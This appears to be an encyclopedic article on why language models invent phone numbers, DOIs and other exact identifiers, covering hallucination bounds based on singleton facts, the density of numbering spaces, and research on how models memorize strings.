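# Fabricated contact details and identifiers in language model output

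## What fabricated identifiers are and how they differ from other errors

A fabricated identifier is a phone number, web address, reference number or other exact string that a language model attributes to an entity although no source links the two. It usually has the right format. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a small bakery's phone number may get one that has the correct area code, length and punctuation but belongs to a stranger. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people now ask many questions they once took to a directory or search engine.

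### How a model comes to write a number

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat a language model as nothing more than this, a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

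P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

When a language model writes a bakery's phone number, the town's name makes one area code very likely, and the format of other phone numbers determines the brackets and the length. But if the model has stored nothing that links the last four digits to this bakery, the probability for each is spread over many digits. The program still picks one each time, and the finished text doesn't show which digits it picked this way.

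The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text, the training data. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* points out that this text has no labels for true and false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn. Later training pushes the model towards useful answers, and many products also let it search the web before it replies.

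False output of this kind is usually called "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the term for plausible falsehoods and give an example very close to a phone number. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang et al. (2023) similarly distinguish factuality, which is whether the output matches the world, from faithfulness, which is whether it matches the instructions and documents supplied. An invented phone number is an extrinsic hallucination and a failure of factuality.

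In *ChatGPT*, a journal editor's account of trying the chatbot as a writing aid, Emsley (2023) prefers "fabrications and falsifications" to "hallucinations". In research ethics, however, those terms imply intent. Here, "fabricated" means that the string has no source and implies nothing about motive.

### Arbitrary, exact and opaque

*Identifiers for the 21st century* (McMurry, Juty and colleagues, 2017), a guide for people who run biological databases, defines an identifier as "a sequence of characters that identifies an entity". This definition is broad enough to cover a person's name. The identifiers that cause trouble in model output are a narrower group. They are arbitrary, opaque strings that each point to one thing and work only if every character is right.

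An identifier is arbitrary when the entity's name does not determine it. For example, "tremor" has the code HP:0001337 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of disease signs, and nothing about the word suggests that code. The gene symbol TP53, however, follows closely from "tumor protein p53". Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, used this contrast to test how arbitrariness affects a model's accuracy. They asked for the identifiers of terms from three vocabularies, balanced between common and rare entries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right gene symbol 95.3% of the time and the right phenotype code 8.8% of the time.

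Arbitrariness does not explain all of that gap. GPT-4o scored 35.6% on Gene Ontology codes, which are just as arbitrary, and Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each kind of code appears in print. Medical authors often write "tremor" but rarely include its code, HP:0001337. Further training separated the effects of frequency and arbitrariness. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on a sample of terms paired with their identifiers, it improved on unseen terms only for gene symbols. With the arbitrary codes, the model could gain little except by memorizing the pairs.

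Database designers make identifiers arbitrary on purpose. McMurry and colleagues advise against building meaning into them, because a meaningful string goes out of date when categories or scientific understanding change. This arbitrariness also makes it impossible to work out an identifier from the name of the thing it refers to.

An identifier has to be exact. In the same phenotype list, seizure is HP:0001250 and ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251, so a model can get nine of the ten characters right and still name a different symptom.

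Because an identifier is arbitrary, it carries no information about its object, and a reader can't tell by eye whether it is correct. DOIs, the permanent reference numbers that publishers attach to articles, are an example. The DOI Foundation's handbook chapter *Numbering* calls a DOI an "opaque string" or "dumb number" from which nobody should infer anything. Some numbering systems, including those for books and bank cards, add a check digit, a final digit computed from the others, so that a program can catch most typing errors. DOIs have no check digit, so a DOI with one digit changed looks as valid as the original. The DOI Foundation's *Considerations about the Use of Check Digits in DOI Names* explains that the omission is deliberate, partly so that publishers can place an existing identifier inside a DOI without altering it.

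### Where a wrong identifier comes from

Suppose a customer asks a model for the phone number of Harrow Lane Bakery, an invented shop whose correct number is 555-0129. (North American numbering authorities reserve 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction.) A wrong answer can arise in at least five different ways.

A model asked for a bakery's phone number may confabulate 555-0174 because those digits fit the town and the format, with no stored or retrieved original behind them. It may misattribute 555-0117, the real number of the florist one line below the bakery on a directory page. It may give a stale identifier, 555-0163, which was the bakery's number until it moved two years ago. It may give a planted identifier, 555-0188, which a fraudster has posted on a dozen web pages as the bakery's order line so that search tools and models will repeat it. Or it may make a copying slip, writing 555-0192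 when it has the bakery's own page open with 555-0129 on it. Of these five errors, only the copying slip is a failure of faithfulness to a correct document.

The customer cannot tell these answers apart, but only the confabulated, misattributed and miscopied numbers are strictly fabricated, since a source did give the stale and planted numbers as the bakery's. The distinction matters because the errors need different fixes. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, draw a similar distinction for web addresses that fail to load. They count an address as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds a copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it doesn't. A fresher search index, or a check before the answer goes out, can address stale links. Fixing hallucinated ones requires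 tying what the system writes more closely to what it retrieved. They acknowledge that the test is imperfect, because the archive has never captured some pages that did exist.

Some errors are hard to classify. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of models that fill in reference lists, describes two cases. GPT-5 returned a real but wrong paper with the same first author, year and disease, which is misattribution of a whole record. Gemini 3 Flash found the right paper but gave a page range that was off by exactly nine pages. The study counts the page range as a fabrication, but a copying error could have produced the same string.

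A source can also be wrong without anyone having planted the error. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traced one to an earlier preprint that cited the same nonexistent paper. The preprint was later corrected. Ansari thinks a model picked up the error from its training data and repeated it, which is plausible but hard to prove from the outside. If so, the model accurately reproduced a citation that had already been invented.

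A model may also give a private person's real number correctly because it memorized a page on which the number appeared. This is not an error in the same sense, since the string is right and the harm lies in the exposure. Press reports tend to conflate this with the wrong-number problem. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months after the two chatbots gave his number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. The chatbots disclosed a real, private number, but they also presented it as somebody else's, so the callers got a wrong answer and the engineer got the calls. The fix depends on whether the models had memorized his number or made it up, though the effect on him is the same.

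### Dense and sparse spaces

The result of using an invented identifier depends on how full the numbering system is. The system's density is the share of well-formed strings that are in use. If a model picked a well-formed string at random, the density would be the chance that the string reached something real. An area code with eight million possible numbers and six million in service has a density of 0.75, so three in four numbers invented at random would belong to somebody.

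PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, is a dense space too, because it assigns serial numbers and most numbers up to the latest are in use. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 clinical scenarios on rare neuromuscular diseases, required a PubMed number for every claim, and looked up each number. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3, 79–83% of the numbers led to real papers in an unrelated field, and 6–8% matched no paper. The rest led to neuromuscular papers, but not necessarily the right ones.

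At the other end are UUIDs, 128-bit identifiers that software generates without using a central registry. *bioGUID*, a paper on identifiers for biodiversity records, notes that two independent systems are very unlikely to produce the same one. This is because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, nearly all of them unused, so a randomly invented UUID almost certainly identifies nothing. Even if the world had issued a billion billion UUIDs, the probability that an invented one matched any of them would be less than one in a billion billion.

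The identifiers that models invent cluster around forms and ranges common in the training data, which can raise the chance of matching a real one well above the share of possible identifiers that are in use. Context can raise it too, because a short number without its prefix will nearly always match a record in some database. McMurry and colleagues point out that the bare number 9606 is valid in many databases. For example, it identifies a PubMed article, a PubChem chemical and an entry in several lists of species.

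Who is affected by an invented identifier depends on how many of the possible values are already in use. An invented UUID gives its user an error message and wastes some of their time. An invented phone number in a busy area code also affects a third person who never used the chatbot. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian reprint of an article by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, opens with a man who spent about a month taking calls from strangers who wanted a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, reportedly sent his way by Google's AI. When few of the possible values are in use and anyone can register a name, there is a different risk, because an attacker can claim a name that models tend to invent.

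Density also determines which checks work. In a sparse space, it is almost enough to check whether the string exists. In a dense one, nearly every string exists, so the checker has to find out who or what it belongs to. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a wrong PubMed number is worse than no citation, since a doctor who spot-checks it finds a real paper and may stop there. Ansari calls this problem "false verifiability". Coding alone, Ansari judged a working identifier attached to the wrong paper to be the main fault in 4 of the 100 NeurIPS citations and an accompanying fault in 29. Rao and colleagues' test for web addresses misses such cases because it doesn't count an invented address as hallucinated if it loads.

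### Whether the category holds up

It is debatable whether fabricated contact details and identifiers deserve their own category, since a wrong phone number could be considered an ordinary factual error.

There is a strong practical case for treating fabricated identifiers separately from other errors. Most errors in prose are a matter of degree. A model unsure of a date can give a vaguer answer that is still useful, such as "sometime in autumn" (an example from Kalai and colleagues), but a phone number has no useful vaguer version. Automated graders can miss this difference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, a language model acting as judge gave partial credit to some DOIs because they began like the correct ones, and human reviewers overruled it because the DOIs belonged to different papers.

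A model also cannot work out the answer by reasoning. Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which anyone who has learned the rule can work out without having seen the case before. Longer reasoning can help a model that miscounts the letters in a word, but it cannot produce an arbitrary fact like the bakery's number. Even a far more capable model would need to have stored the number or be able to look it up.

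Identifiers are also easier to check than a paragraph of history. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, chose web addresses as their measure of fabrication for this reason. They put 1,715 questions to models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 generations, extracted 2,445 distinct addresses from the answers, and used a short script to try loading each one. Rao and colleagues also point out that existence is a yes-or-no matter that a program can test from outside. The advantage shrinks when a large share of possible identifiers are in use, because the script then also needs a trustworthy record of who owns each one.

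The objections come mostly from theory. The statistical account of hallucination covers arbitrary facts in general, and its lower bound on errors depends on how many of those facts appear only once in the training data. Phone numbers are arbitrary facts, just as birthdays are. They differ in degree, because a birthday has 364 wrong alternatives and a phone number has millions, so a guessed phone number is almost never right. But the important distinction in the theory is between rare and repeated facts, and identifiers can be either. A national airline's helpline appears on thousands of pages, while the bakery's number may appear on only one.

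Published taxonomies do not set identifiers apart either. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) puts factual errors and fabrications in one class. Rao and colleagues, working from the scheme of Huang et al., classify invented web addresses as factual fabrication, meaning output that cannot be verified, rather than as claims that contradict known facts. *HAD* (2025), which describes models trained to detect hallucinations, uses a similar split and lists "fabricated entity" as one type of fabrication. These schemes work better for identifiers when few of the possible values are in use. An invented UUID is a fabrication that matches nothing real, but an invented phone number that belongs to a dentist contradicts the established fact that the number is the dentist's. The same model error would therefore be classified differently depending on how many of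 the possible values were already assigned.

Those who object to treating fabricated identifiers as a separate category are right that a model invents a phone number for the same reasons it invents a birthday. The category is still useful because fabricated identifiers differ from other errors in who they harm and which checks catch them, and because an approximately correct identifier is of little use.

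The boundary of this category is blurred, especially for web addresses. *Use of globally unique identifiers (GUIDs) to link herbarium specimen records*, a paper on labelling plant collections, classes them as transparent identifiers because a person can tell from them who owns the record. A model can use the same connection to guess an address. If a firm has a distinctive name, adding ".com" to it is a sensible guess and often correct, as TP53 is for tumor protein p53. The rest of the address is harder to guess, particularly for a single PDF whose address includes a date and a file number. Feldman and colleagues found that article titles and other references in words were slightly more accurate than web addresses, though the counts were small (17 good and 13 bad for an early GPT-4). They attributed the difference to the relatively arbitrary characters in most addresses.

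## Why a good predictor still invents strings it has not learned

A language model that predicts text well will state some false facts even if everything in its training data is true. Kalai and Vempala proved this for arbitrary facts in a simplified setting. They also showed that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Later papers extended the result to questions and answers, tested it on small models and relaxed its assumptions. The result explains a good deal about invented phone numbers, but much less about invented references to well-known papers.

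### Estimating what is missing

The proof rests on an old problem in statistics. Suppose someone collects 1,000 mentions of business phone numbers at random from the web. The missing mass is the probability that the next mention will concern a business not yet in the collection. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of businesses that appear exactly once, called singletons, divided by the total number of mentions. If 200 of the 1,000 mentions are singletons, the missing mass is about 20%.

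This works because the next mention will come from the same source as the mentions already collected. If one of those is removed at random, the chance that its business is absent from the other 999 is exactly 20%, because that happens only when the mention is a singleton. The next mention has about the same chance of naming a new business.

The estimate improves with sample size. The proof by Kalai and colleagues uses a guarantee that, 99% of the time, the estimate will be within about 6 percentage points of the truth for 10,000 mentions and within about 0.06 points for 100 million.

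### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala treat a model's training data as a sample of this kind. The missing mass is then the share of facts in new text that the training data lacks.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, statements that a calibrated language model produces with probability z should, on average, turn up with probability z in the kind of text it learned from. They define calibration for whole facts instead of tokens because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

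Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction. To show this, Kalai and colleagues consider all the answers to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability for those answers differs from how often they occur, scaling their probabilities slightly in the right direction will improve its predictions. Training that can make such simple adjustments will therefore tend to remove the difference.

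The bound follows from calibration and the missing mass. Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text are missing from the training data. A model that gave all of its probability to facts from the training data would overestimate their frequency, since they make up only 80% of new text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. Nothing in that data links an unlisted bakery to one phone number rather than another, so the model has no basis for favoring the true statements. If there are eight million possible numbers, 7,999,999 of them are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

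In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Kalai and Vempala call singletons "monofacts". There are about eight million wrong phone numbers for every right one, so the term with the factor of 300 is about 0.00004, which is negligible. The term 7/√n allows for chance in the sample.

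The bound could not be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorizes every fact it sees and invents new ones at the singleton rate. This algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than the singleton rate.

This first version of the theorem covers a model that writes without a question to answer, and it does not account for the reply "I don't know". The 2025 paper added questions and that reply.

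### Giving an answer is harder than judging one

Kalai and colleagues reached the new result by comparing the task of producing a valid answer with the task of judging whether a proposed answer is valid, which they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items for the second task are valid answers from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors.

Any language model can do the second task. Let E be the set of possible wrong answers. If the model gives a proposed answer a probability above 1/|E|, count that as a vote for "valid", and otherwise as a vote for "error". The paper proves that a model that often misjudges answers in this way must also often produce wrong ones:

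err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c| − δ

In this formula, err is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges. For each question c, V_c is the set of acceptable answers, including "I don't know", and E_c is the set of wrong ones. The threshold uses the smallest E_c. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration, defined as the difference between how often the model's answers fall above the threshold and how often answers from the training distribution do.

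The factor of 2 arises because a valid answer has half the weight in the half-and-half test that it has in ordinary text. If the model rates many valid answers too low, calibration requires it to give low-rated answers as much total probability as they have in the training distribution, and nearly all the other low-rated answers are wrong. Wrong answers that the model rates too high also appear at least twice as often in its output as in the test.

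If a bakery is absent from the training data, the model has no information about its number, so its expected error rate on the test items is one half, however it classifies the possible numbers. Doubling that rate gives 1, so when the model does name a number for such a bakery, it will almost always be wrong. The singleton rate estimates how many questions are like this.

The paper calls a question a singleton if it appears exactly once, with a real answer, among the N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. If 50 businesses each appear once and another 50 each appear nine times, half the businesses are singletons, but the singleton rate is 50/500, or 10%, because N counts training examples rather than businesses.

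Theorem 2 covers questions that each have a single correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min_c |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The theorem also gives an upper limit. There is an efficient algorithm with δ = 0 for which, again with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≤ sr − sr/(max_c |E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

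### A worked example

Suppose a model learns from N = 100 million examples of questions about phone numbers and the singleton rate is 20%. The sampling correction, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, is about 0.015. With eight million possible numbers, 2/|E_c| is 0.00000025. The model's error rate is then at least 18.5% minus the miscalibration δ. If δ were 0.05, the bound would fall to 13.5%. The calibrated algorithm in the second half of the theorem would have an error rate between 18.5% and 20.1%.

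With fewer examples, the sampling correction soon exceeds the singleton rate:

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound if sr = 20% and δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | none |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 8.2% |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 15.8% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.5% |

With fewer than about 307,000 examples, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so any model satisfies it. This is because chance could account for the singletons in a small sample, not because a model with less training data makes fewer errors. To apply the theorem to a single kind of identifier, one should count only the examples of that kind, and a specialized code may well have fewer than 307,000.

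The earlier theorem is less demanding here because its sampling term, 7/√n, is only 0.07 for 10,000 documents, while the 2025 correction is 0.90. But the earlier theorem doesn't cover questions or abstention.

### Tests with controlled training data

Nobody outside the companies can count the singletons in a commercial model's training data, so researchers have tested the theory on models whose data they made themselves. In the main test, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a row from a film database listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts were repeated, trained each model on 10,000 rows and had it write 10,000 more.

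As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false rows rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theory predicts this increase, but the rates are compatible with the bound only because miscalibration rose too. When the training data contains only singletons, the bound starts from 100%, and miscalibration has to account for most of the gap between that and 50%. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and kinds of data, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide rather than a formula for predicting error rates.

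They then took four older transformer models that had already been trained, two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again made fewer false statements when it was lower.

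The study also tested the theory's other claim, that a model can hallucinate less if it gives up some calibration. Near the end of training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, which made the model overconfident about those facts. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, however, repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10% when done early and increased it when done late. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's design, in which the model reads text in one direction only, so the 8–10% reduction is probably the better guide to them.

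The repetition would do little for someone who wants a phone number. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in free writing and, separately, how often the model correctly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". In T5-Small, late repetition reduced false statements in free writing but left accuracy on these prompts about the same. The model wrote more about facts it had already learned well, but it did not learn the missing ones. This does not help a customer who asks for a particular bakery's number if the model has not learned that number.

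The results also call for caution because these models are tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning on short biographies is very different from pretraining on the web. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory.

### Giving up calibration, and guessing well

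Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that an uncalibrated model can avoid inventing facts only if it stops producing new statements altogether. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since all the training data is assumed to be true. They prove that a model that innovates also nearly always hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

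Their result is strong when true statements are rare. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements the model has not seen, then with a probability of at least 1 − d, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times 1 − K/(d|U|). With a million businesses and eight million possible phone numbers, there are eight trillion ways to pair a business with a number. If each business has one number, only a million of those pairings are true. If d is 0.01, then with a probability of at least 99%, more than 99.99% of the probability that a model gives to unseen pairings goes to false ones. This assumes every unseen pairing is equally likely to be true.

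The paper is weaker on how much a calibrated model must hallucinate. Das and Srivastava drop Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in new text, but their bound contains the missing mass divided by K + 1, which is practically zero with a million true statements. The new theorem explains well where false statements come from, but it does not replace the older one as an estimate of how many to expect.

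Their experiments used only n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. In synthetic biographical records, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. The two rates also matched closely for models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. But there the judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether a text could plausibly be a review, so an invented phone number would pass.

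All these proofs assume that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that this is wrong for science, where known results make some new claims more plausible than others. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements whose probability of being true lies between two limits, α and β. A model that makes statements from the frontier will, on average, make between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones for every false one. If both limits are one half, it will average one true statement, or discovery, for every false one.

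On this account, singletons are useful as well as harmful, because they determine how much probability a calibrated model gives to new statements of any kind. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. More singletons in the training data led to more correct proposals, but this relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

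Guessable identifiers, such as gene symbols and many firms' home pages, belong on the frontier, but phone numbers do not. If all eight million numbers are equally likely, a model can expect about one correct guess for every eight million wrong ones, and the original assumption is close to the truth.

### How well the theory fits a small firm's number

A small firm's phone number is close to the ideal case for the theorem because it is arbitrary and may appear on only one page. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a steady fraction of entities appear exactly once however large the collection grows. Adding more web pages to the training data will therefore repeat some old numbers but also introduce new ones that appear only once.

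But the theorem is about small firms as a group. It does not show that a model will get Harrow Lane Bakery's number wrong because the number appeared only once. The algorithm behind the upper limit reproduces every fact in its training data, including the singletons, and makes mistakes only on facts that are not there. Singletons matter because they indicate how many similar facts are missing. Whether a real model retains a number that appeared once in training is a separate question.

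To learn an identifier, a model must often see it paired with its entity. A famous hospital may appear on thousands of pages while the direct line of one of its clinics appears on only one. Similarly, the word "tremor" is far more common in print than its code.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for real phone numbers, but some of these failures hardly matter. For example, phone numbers are not uniformly random, because phone companies assign them in blocks. But even if a model could work out the first six digits of a ten-digit number, 9,999 wrong endings would remain, and the correction 2/|E_c| would be only 0.0002.

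Other departures from the assumptions probably make errors more common. Real training data contains stale and planted numbers. The 2025 theorem also assumes that people ask about each business as often as the training data mentions it, but people often need to look up a number because the business is obscure. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training, which can turn a number that appeared on several copies of a page into a singleton.

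The effect of documents that contain many facts is less certain, because both theorems count one fact per training example, while a directory page may list hundreds of numbers. Kalai and Vempala allow that such documents could make hallucination less common than their bound implies.

The bound's most important limit is that it applies to a model straight after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage and less so after later training, according to a chart that both papers reprint. Answering such questions is much easier than producing a phone number, so the chart is only indirect evidence about identifiers. Still, it suggests that companies do not keep their models as calibrated as the theorem requires.

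A model that always answers "I don't know" never invents a number. The theorem does not rule out such a model, because it declines far more often than people do in its training data and is therefore badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the more useful example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and declines all others. They argue that chatbots still guess mainly because most tests of models give no credit for declining. Web search can also help, since a number missing from the training data may be on a page that the model can open.

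### Why references are different

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the bound does not explain them well. Scholars publish to be noticed, as Kalai and Vempala point out, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Few references other than very recent ones should therefore be singletons. When the singleton rate is near zero, the minimum error rate implied by the theorem is also near zero.

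*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates Theorem 2 with the same correction terms and returns to this puzzle. There is no contradiction, because a model whose lower bound on errors is zero can still make errors for other reasons. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores publication titles less well than a database built from the same training data would. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested limited capacity as a cause, since a model has to fit references into the same parameters (the internal numbers set by training) as everything else it learns.

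The argument about publicity is less certain for a paper's identifiers than for its title and authors. A web page or CV that lists a paper may leave out its DOI, and PubMed numbers are even rarer in ordinary prose. The training data could therefore contain a paper's title many times but its identifier once or never, in which case the singleton argument would apply to the identifier. It would not apply to the DOI of a much-cited paper that appears in hundreds of reference lists. Getting that DOI wrong would suggest that the model failed to store or recall a string that appeared many times in its training data.

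## How models store exact strings and what they write when they have not

Whether a model has stored a phone number depends largely on how often the number appeared in its training data. A model that hasn't stored the number may still answer, partly because the signals that make it decline seem to depend more on whether it recognizes the business than on whether it has stored the number.

### One number, token by token

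Suppose Harrow Lane Bakery is in New York and its full number is 212-555-0129. Before a model can read or write this number, a program called a tokenizer has to divide it into tokens. Some tokenizers give each digit its own token. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open model studied in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), writes 17 as a 1 followed by a 7. Other tokenizers group digits. One that takes up to three digits at a time from the left would divide the bakery's number into 212, 555, 012 and 9, with the hyphens in between. It would divide the digits of the international format, +12125550129, into 121, 255, 501 and 29.

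The two versions share no digit tokens, so a model that learned the number from pages in one format may have trouble giving it in the other. Even a space can matter. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose numbers, Ansari (2026) points out that most tokenizers have different tokens for 17 with and without a space in front, and that models assign them very different probabilities.

The area code of a phone number is easy for a model to get right because "New York" and "212" appear together on many pages. The country code is even easier, but the model has to recall most of the remaining digits.

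*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) measured how often Pythia, a family of open models built for research, reproduced phone numbers from its training data. Given text from that data, the models reproduced only about 3% of US and Canadian numbers in full, but they got the area code right much more often. Larger models generally did better on area codes but not on the remaining digits.

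A correct area code does not prove that the model memorized anything, since the text before it may have named the town. Even a match for the whole number is weak evidence of memorization when strong cues to the answer accompany it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) scores these cues for each match. For MGPT2-560M, a small multilingual model, it counts 17 exact phone number matches across eight languages, with high average cue scores of at least 0.86 in each language.

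A later digit in a number can depend on the model's internal state before the first digit, as well as on the digits already written. When Huang and Liu asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, it answered 17. They then increased the activity of a single neuron just before the answer and removed the change before the model processed its first digit. The first digit was still 1, but the second changed from 7 to 5. The text was identical at that point, so the difference must have come from internal results that the model had kept from the earlier step. This was one selected case, and on another prompt the same intervention shifted the probabilities without changing the answer.

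### How errors multiply

Small doubts about each digit multiply. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of 95% at each of ten steps, the probability for the whole number is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 95% for the whole number, it would need about 99.5% for each digit. Longer identifiers are less forgiving:

| Probability of each correct character | Four digits | Ten digits | UUID (32 characters) |
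|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 96.8% |

Always choosing the most probable digit does not avoid the problem. If the model is calibrated, a digit it gives a 95% probability is wrong one time in twenty.

Real recall is probably less even than this. A model may have stored one shop's number almost perfectly and another's not at all. Suppose it gets every digit right for 94.4% of shops and writes random digits for the rest. About 95% of all its digits will be correct, as before, but so will about 94% of the whole numbers. Accuracy per digit is therefore not enough to work out how many of the numbers would reach the right shop.

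One mistake can also cause another. If the model writes 555-013 when the bakery's number starts with 555-012, the text no longer matches anything the model has stored, and the model may have to guess the final digit. It can't go back and change the 3 unless it drafts its answer first.

### What models memorize

Researchers usually test whether a model has memorized a passage by giving it the beginning and checking whether it continues word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could reproduce parts of its training data exactly, including phone numbers. Their later paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that memorization grows log-linearly with model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length, so each tenfold increase in one of these adds roughly the same amount to the share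 of passages a model can reproduce. The effect of size also held in other model families, but the effect of copies was less regular.

Repetition is still the best-established cause of memorization. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls its effect the most widely corroborated finding in this research and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models seldom memorize passages with few copies in the training data, and cites a comparison in which models produced ten times as much memorized text when developers had left duplicates in. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorized a bakery's phone number if the number appears on only one page, although larger models are more likely to have done so.

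These results are harder to apply to ordinary questions because prompt length affects how much a model reproduces. *Shared Path* (2025) tested multilingual models with prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens and found that longer prompts generally brought out more memorized text. "What is Harrow Lane Bakery's phone number?" is much shorter than any of these and may not resemble the page where the number appeared, so a model could have stored the number and still fail to produce it when a customer asks. However, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* found that Pythia-6.9B still reproduced a good deal of personal information after only ten tokens of context.

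Random strings are harder to learn than sentences, at least at first. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), models saw a set of study items one, two or three times. After two exposures, the best models recalled ordinary sentences very well but were still close to chance on random strings. After three, the best also recalled the random strings well. Three copies of a phone number on the web may not have the same effect, because a lot of other text can come between them in pretraining.

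With enough repetition, greater randomness can even help a model memorize a string. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) describes models that saw the same random string repeatedly. In an initial guessing phase, they learned only which characters were common, and then they began to memorize the order. They guessed best on strings made from two or four different letters, but they memorized strings from 13- and 26-letter alphabets first. Llama 2 13B learned the two- and four-letter strings last, and other models never learned them. Phone numbers use ten digits, which puts them between the four- and 13-letter alphabets.

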